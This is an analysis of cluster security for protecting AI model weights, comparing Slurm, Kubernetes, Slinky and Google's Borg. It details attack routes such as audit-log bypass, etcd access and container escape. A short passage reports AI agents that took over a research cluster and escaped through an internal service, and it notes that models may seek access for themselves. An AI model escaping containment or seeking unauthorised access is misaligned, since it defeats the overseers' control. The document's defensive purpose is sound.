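Giving each node a separate identity could greatly reduce the risk. If 64 of a cluster's 10,000 nodes are training the secret model, an attacker on a conventional Slurm cluster can use the key from any of the 10,000. With separate identities, the attacker ideally has to compromise one of the 64. At the invented compromise rate of 0.01% per node per year, the yearly chance that an attacker compromises a useful node falls from 63% to 0.6%.

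That result may not hold if all 10,000 nodes still mount the checkpoint storage, because root on any of them may be able to read the files without going through Kubernetes. Nodes also run helper programs for networking, monitoring and GPU management, some of which have broad permissions. Security researchers at Palo Alto Networks found that in half the Kubernetes platforms they tested, escaping from any one container had been enough to take over the cluster. Unit 42's *Mitigating RBAC-Based Privilege Escalation in Popular Kubernetes Platforms* reports that this has since been fixed in the platforms' built-in components, but that add-ons from other companies may reintroduce it. A helper with broad permissions on every node poses much the same risk as Slurm's shared key, but an administrator may not know it is there.

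An attacker with root on a node can also bypass the API server. The Kubernetes documentation on such bypasses says that someone who controls a node's files can start pods without approval from admission control, and that these pods may not appear in the cluster's records. An attacker with direct access to a kubelet can run commands in every container on that node without leaving an entry in the audit log. One permission that looks read-only allows the same thing, and the Kubernetes developers strengthened their warning about it in January 2026.

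The damage is much worse if an attacker reaches etcd, the database where Kubernetes stores the cluster's state. A certificate that etcd trusts usually gives full access to the database, because administrators rarely have a practical way to grant less. Ordinary compute nodes shouldn't hold such a certificate, but the machines that run the API server do, so they need at least as much protection as Slurm's controller.

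### Kubernetes has cooperative tenants too

Academic centres trust their users because they have vetted them. Kubernetes developed in companies, where the people sharing a cluster are often colleagues. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* says teams within one organisation often have some trust in one another but still need access rules and quotas. The guide distinguishes soft sharing from hard sharing, as HPE does for supercomputers. In extreme cases, tenants who don't trust one another may each need a separate cluster on separate hardware.

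Cloud providers make a similar distinction. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* gives employees and contractors as examples of "semi-trusted" tenants, for whom soft sharing is suitable. A frontier developer's researchers would fall into this group by default, although they count as possible thieves under RAND's SL3.

AI agents fit even less well. *Kubernetes multi-tenant governance*, a guide for administrators, puts anyone running arbitrary outside code in an untrusted tier, where namespaces are no longer enough. It advises administrators who can't define "semi-trusted" for their organisation to assume they are in the untrusted tier. An agent that writes and runs its own code probably belongs there too, even if the employee who started it is trustworthy.

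Some of the defaults are also better suited to tenants who trust each other. Unless an administrator intervenes, every pod can contact every other pod, and their traffic is unencrypted. Administrators can write network rules to separate pods, but the rules have no effect if the cluster's networking software doesn't support them. An administrator moving from Slurm could easily see the rules listed and assume they are in force. The kubelet also accepts anonymous requests by default, though most Kubernetes providers change this.

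The biggest technical limitation is that containers on a machine share its Linux kernel. A kernel flaw that gives an ordinary Slurm user root may therefore also let a program escape its container. Copy Fail, the Linux flaw of April 2026, posed both risks. Developers can run each container in its own virtual machine, or use software such as gVisor, which itself handles many of the requests a container would otherwise make to the kernel. The Kubernetes developers describe such sandboxes as a common recommendation for untrusted code.

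GPU training makes isolation harder because the programs need close access to the hardware. RDMA programs, for example, usually have to lock part of their memory in place, and containers often receive a special permission for this. Kubernetes' Baseline security level doesn't allow that permission. The built-in check applies one level to a whole namespace, so an administrator who needs this single exception may move the namespace to the Privileged level, which removes all the check's other restrictions too. A custom rule can allow just the one permission but takes more work.

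CoreWeave's *Docker-in-Docker* shows how much isolation customers may have to give up to run a common AI workload. The guide, last updated in June 2026, is for customers who run Slurm on CoreWeave's Kubernetes service and want to use benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests models on programming tasks. To start containers inside a compute pod, the customer has to make the pod privileged, turn off a Linux protection called AppArmor and give users administrator rights in the pod. CoreWeave warns that users can then escape the resource limits Slurm set for them, tamper with other containers in the pod and reach devices outside their allocation. These concessions are reasonable for testing a harmless program, but the programs being tested are increasingly AI agents, which may not be harmless.

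Recent flaws have broken both kinds of boundary. In March 2025, a flaw in ingress-nginx, an add-on that directs web traffic into a cluster, let an attacker on the internal network obtain every Secret without logging in. That July, the security company Wiz disclosed that a flaw in NVIDIA's software for giving containers access to GPUs let a malicious container take control of its host machine. A training cluster may not need ingress-nginx, but it can hardly run without the GPU software.

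### OpenAI's research clusters in 2024

The most useful public example of a Kubernetes cluster built to protect weights is more than two years old. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published in June 2024, describes clusters on Microsoft's Azure cloud and identifies unreleased weights as the most important thing to protect. McKay's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* called it a rare glimpse of such a system.

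Kubernetes supplied several of OpenAI's protections. Role-based permissions limited what each researcher could do, and admission control restricted containers' privileges and network access. Workloads could contact only approved internet destinations. OpenAI used gVisor for some higher-risk tasks.

OpenAI's most direct protection for the weights was separate from Kubernetes. Employees requested access to sensitive resources through AccessManager, a service OpenAI had built. More than one person had to approve access to storage that held weights, and the permission expired after a set time. Azure then checked each request to that storage. A company could do much the same with a Slurm cluster if its storage accepted those temporary permissions instead of numeric user IDs. Some of the apparent advantage of Kubernetes therefore comes from better storage.

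AccessManager also used GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest role that would meet an employee's request. People still made the decision, so the model could save them work but not grant access. That separation matters more now that models can deliberately seek access for themselves.

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the design would change, and the biggest published change since then concerns untrusted code. In 2024, gVisor was an extra precaution for certain tasks. The August 2026 rules require a stronger sandbox for every workload that runs model-written code. The 2024 description also concentrates on the approved routes from the cluster to the internet, but in July 2026 agents got out through an internal software service that had its own internet connection. A list of permitted destinations is only as safe as the services on it, and an internal service can easily look harmless.

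According to public accounts, the research cluster that the agents took over in that case ran on Kubernetes. This shows that Kubernetes doesn't make a cluster safe by itself. It isn't evidence that Slurm would have done better, because nobody ran the same agents on a comparable Slurm cluster, and root access to a machine is dangerous under either system. The other intrusions of 2026 are even less helpful for a comparison, because reports attribute them to a public dashboard at Fugaku, an ageing system at Lengau and a GPU driver in Gwangju rather than to a scheduler.

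### Slurm inside Kubernetes

A developer that wants both Slurm's scheduling and Kubernetes' controls can try to combine them. SchedMD's Slinky project offers two ways to do this, with very different effects on security.

The better-documented one, slurm-operator, runs a whole Slurm cluster inside Kubernetes. The controller and each compute node's slurmd run in pods. Researchers log in and submit scripts as before. SchedMD (2025) explains that Kubernetes plays no part in scheduling or managing their jobs. Admission control therefore checks slurmd's pod when the pod starts, but not the thousands of jobs that Slurm may later run inside it. If a thief submits a job that copies a checkpoint, Kubernetes receives no request it could refuse.

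Slurm's shared key also remains. In its guide to installing Slinky on OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes, Red Hat (2026) tells administrators to create Slurm's authentication keys as Kubernetes Secrets, which the cluster makes available to the pods that need them. Kubernetes adds ways to steal the key, because anyone who can read Secrets or create pods in Slurm's namespace can obtain it without accessing a compute node.

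The same guide includes an exception to OpenShift's limits on user IDs, because Slurm's programs must run under a specific ID. The exception applies to the namespace's default service account, so other pods that use this account can choose their user IDs too. This simplifies installation, but a developer with secret weights should create a separate service account that only Slurm uses.

NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm* describes another change, in which worker pods accept the identity in the Slurm credential instead of looking it up in a user directory. Administrators no longer have to maintain user accounts on every node, but the key becomes more valuable to an attacker because the nodes have no independent record to check a forged identity against.

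Hardening rules, such as Lincoln Laboratory's rule of giving each node to one user at a time, may also stop working as intended. Red Hat describes an advanced arrangement in which two slurmd pods run on the same physical machine and appear to Slurm as two nodes. Slurm could then give each node to a different user, even though both users would share one kernel. According to NVIDIA, slurm-operator currently assumes one worker pod per machine. A developer that cares about isolation should keep to one worker pod per machine.

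NVIDIA also writes that several users' jobs on one worker are "fully isolated" because Slurm can enforce resource limits, but this overstates the security. The limits stop one job from using another's share of memory or processor time, but both jobs still share the same kernel.

Slinky has security benefits, mostly in maintenance. Administrators can prepare a new worker image with a patched version of Slurm, and the operator installs it on each node after the current job finishes. That makes it easier to keep thousands of nodes up to date. Slinky wouldn't have solved the kernel problems of spring 2026, because a pod uses its host machine's kernel, and somebody still has to update and reboot that machine.

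Slinky's other design, slurm-bridge, is more promising for protecting weights. Slurm chooses where each job should run, but the job itself is a Kubernetes pod. SchedMD's *Slinky Slurm Bridge* describes an admission controller that sends pods in selected namespaces through Slurm's scheduler. Since each job is a pod, the developer can check its program, give it a service account and attach only the storage it needs. The developer still benefits from Slurm's information about queues and networks, but no longer has to rely on its user IDs to control who can read a checkpoint.

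Slurm-operator mostly adds a layer to defend, while slurm-bridge can change who is trusted. With either one, the developer has to protect administrator accounts on two systems, and an attacker may need only one of those accounts.

### Borg and reviewed code

Google's in-house scheduler, Borg, goes further than ordinary Kubernetes by linking access to data with the code that uses it, through a check called Binary Authorization for Borg. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, says the check is meant to stop an employee acting alone, or someone using that employee's account, from getting at sensitive data.

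When an engineer changes a program, at least one other engineer has to approve the change before it enters Google's main code repository. A locked-down build system then turns the code into a runnable program and signs a certificate recording which sources went into it. If anyone alters the program afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

The program runs on Borg under a service identity that has permission to read the data. Each service has a policy stating which code and settings may use its identity. When somebody submits a job, Borg's controller checks it against the policy. The job must pass before the controller issues the cryptographic certificate that proves the job's identity to the storage system. Even an employee authorised to start the service can't start an unreviewed version of it.

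Under Slurm, someone who steals user 5012's account gets her permission to read the checkpoint. Under Google's arrangement, user 5012 doesn't need that permission, because it belongs to the reviewed training program. The thief could still propose a change to the program that leaks the weights, but a reviewer would have to approve it. An AI agent working under her account would need the same approval.

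Google rechecks running jobs at least once a day and tells the service's owners if one no longer meets its policy. In an emergency, staff can override the initial check by giving a reason. The override alerts the service's owners and a central security team, and the system keeps a record of the code. Such an override is sensible for a web service that has to come back online quickly, but it is more dangerous for weights because a thief needs only one copy and could finish before anyone reads the alert. A developer should either require a second person for the override or make sure it never unlocks the checkpoint.

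The arrangement has a more serious gap for AI research. Google acknowledges that human review before every run doesn't suit the iterative development of machine-learning code, and says it uses other controls there, but doesn't describe them. A large training run may use nearly the same program for weeks, so reviewing that program is practical, but exploratory research falls under Google's exemption. Google also doesn't review every change in the outside software it imports, and modern training programs contain a lot of such software.

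Reviewed code can't protect the weights from an attacker with root on a node running it, either. The attacker can read the program's memory or use its certificate while the job lasts. As on Kubernetes, the improvement is that root on other nodes doesn't automatically give the same access.

There is little public evidence about how well Binary Authorization works against determined insiders. However, Lees and Chuvakin (2025) report in *How Google Does It* that Borg starts more than 4 billion containers a week, so automatic checks of this kind don't make a large cluster unusable. Most of those containers run Google's services, so the figure is weak evidence about training workloads.

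Other in-house schedulers don't necessarily share Borg's protections. Meta built MAST to place jobs across data centres, and xAI promises better isolation in its advertisement but doesn't explain it. A private scheduler will have fewer published flaws because fewer outsiders can study it, but it may have just as many unpublished ones. Keeping it secret also does little to protect against employees, or against agents that can read the company's code.

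### Could Slurm check the code?

Slurm has some of the features it would need. Administrators can add a plugin that inspects each job when it reaches the controller and changes or refuses it. They could use such a plugin to reject any job on the weight cluster that doesn't name a signed container image.

As in an SL5 enclave, the signature would have to cover everything the job runs. Otherwise, a researcher could get a script approved and then change a program that it starts. The node would have to refuse to run anything unsigned.

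Stopping the storage from trusting user numbers is harder. As long as the file system gives the checkpoint to any process running under user number 5012, an attacker who forges that number can read the checkpoint without using the reviewed program. The developer would need a separate service that gives each approved job a short-lived credential, and storage that accepts nothing else.

Like a service that hands out Kerberos credentials, it couldn't rely on Slurm to recognise a forged job. It would have to check the signed approval itself and get proof from the node's hardware that the approved program is running there. Google had an easier task because Borg's controller already issued the certificates that Google's storage systems recognised.

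A capable engineering team could probably build all this for one training cluster. Slurm would then control when and where a job runs, while other software would control what the job can read. This is a good division of responsibilities, though most of the security would come from the new software and very little from Slurm. The new software would also be useful after a move to Kubernetes, so building it is a safer use of engineering time than further refining Slurm's own authentication.

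### What a move would cost

Slurm and Kubernetes had different purposes from the start. SchedMD's *Kubernetes Operator for Slurm Clusters* describes Kubernetes as best for programs that run indefinitely on a single machine, and Slurm as best for jobs that run for a limited time on many machines. The difference is real, although SchedMD has an interest in the comparison.

Gang scheduling, which starts all parts of a job together, is the clearest example. If 100 nodes are free and two jobs need 64 each, Slurm starts one job and leaves 36 nodes for smaller ones. Kubernetes' standard scheduler has traditionally placed pods one at a time, so it could give each job 50 nodes, leaving neither able to start and all 100 nodes idle. Add-ons such as Volcano and Kueue prevent this, and Anthropic has written its own extensions. But each add-on needs permission to manage other people's workloads, so the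 developer has to guard it as carefully as the scheduler.

In *Slurm Operator*, a presentation on Slinky, Malinowski, Mutschelknaus and Warnicke contrast supercomputing with a cloud tradition in which users share nodes and give little thought to the network's layout. Sharing can make a program's speed uneven, which can slow training because a job has to wait for its slowest part. On 80,000 GPUs at an assumed price of $2 an hour each, a 1% slowdown would cost about $14 million a year.

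A well-run system can avoid most of that loss. NVIDIA uses slurm-operator on clusters of more than 8,000 GPUs and found that communication between GPUs was as fast as on ordinary Slurm. That is good evidence that containers needn't slow training down. But Slurm was still placing the jobs, so the result doesn't show that Kubernetes' own scheduler places them equally well.

Moving staff and their working practices to a new scheduler is harder than replacing the software. NVIDIA notes that most organisations training at scale have spent years building up job scripts, accounting and rules for sharing machines fairly. Coding agents can probably convert many of the scripts. Permissions are harder, because an old group may have access to a directory for a reason that nobody remembers. Administrators who copy every permission to the new system keep the old risks, but if they remove too many, researchers'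 jobs will fail and somebody will be tempted to grant broad access until a deadline has passed.

Google's experience suggests enforcing rules from the start. Lees and Chuvakin recall that Google first ran Binary Authorization in a mode that reported violations without blocking them. This avoided disruption, but staff spent their time fixing problems that the system could have prevented. Google now usually enforces the rules on new projects almost from the beginning. It also found enforcement very difficult when teams used different tools, as many research groups do.

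The move from Slurm may be the most dangerous period. The old and new clusters would probably run side by side for several months, and researchers would want the same checkpoints on both. If both clusters mount the same storage, an attacker with root on an old Slurm node can still read the files that the new cluster protects. If the developer copies the checkpoints instead, it has two sets to guard and may forget to delete one. In either case, moving 9,900 of 10,000 nodes adds little security if the remaining 100 can still reach the weights.

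A developer that decides to move should therefore start with the checkpoints. It can put them in storage that only approved workloads can open, block the old cluster's access to them, and move the secret model's training before other workloads. Ordinary experiments can stay on Slurm for as long as researchers like, because a hostile account there would then have no route to the weights.
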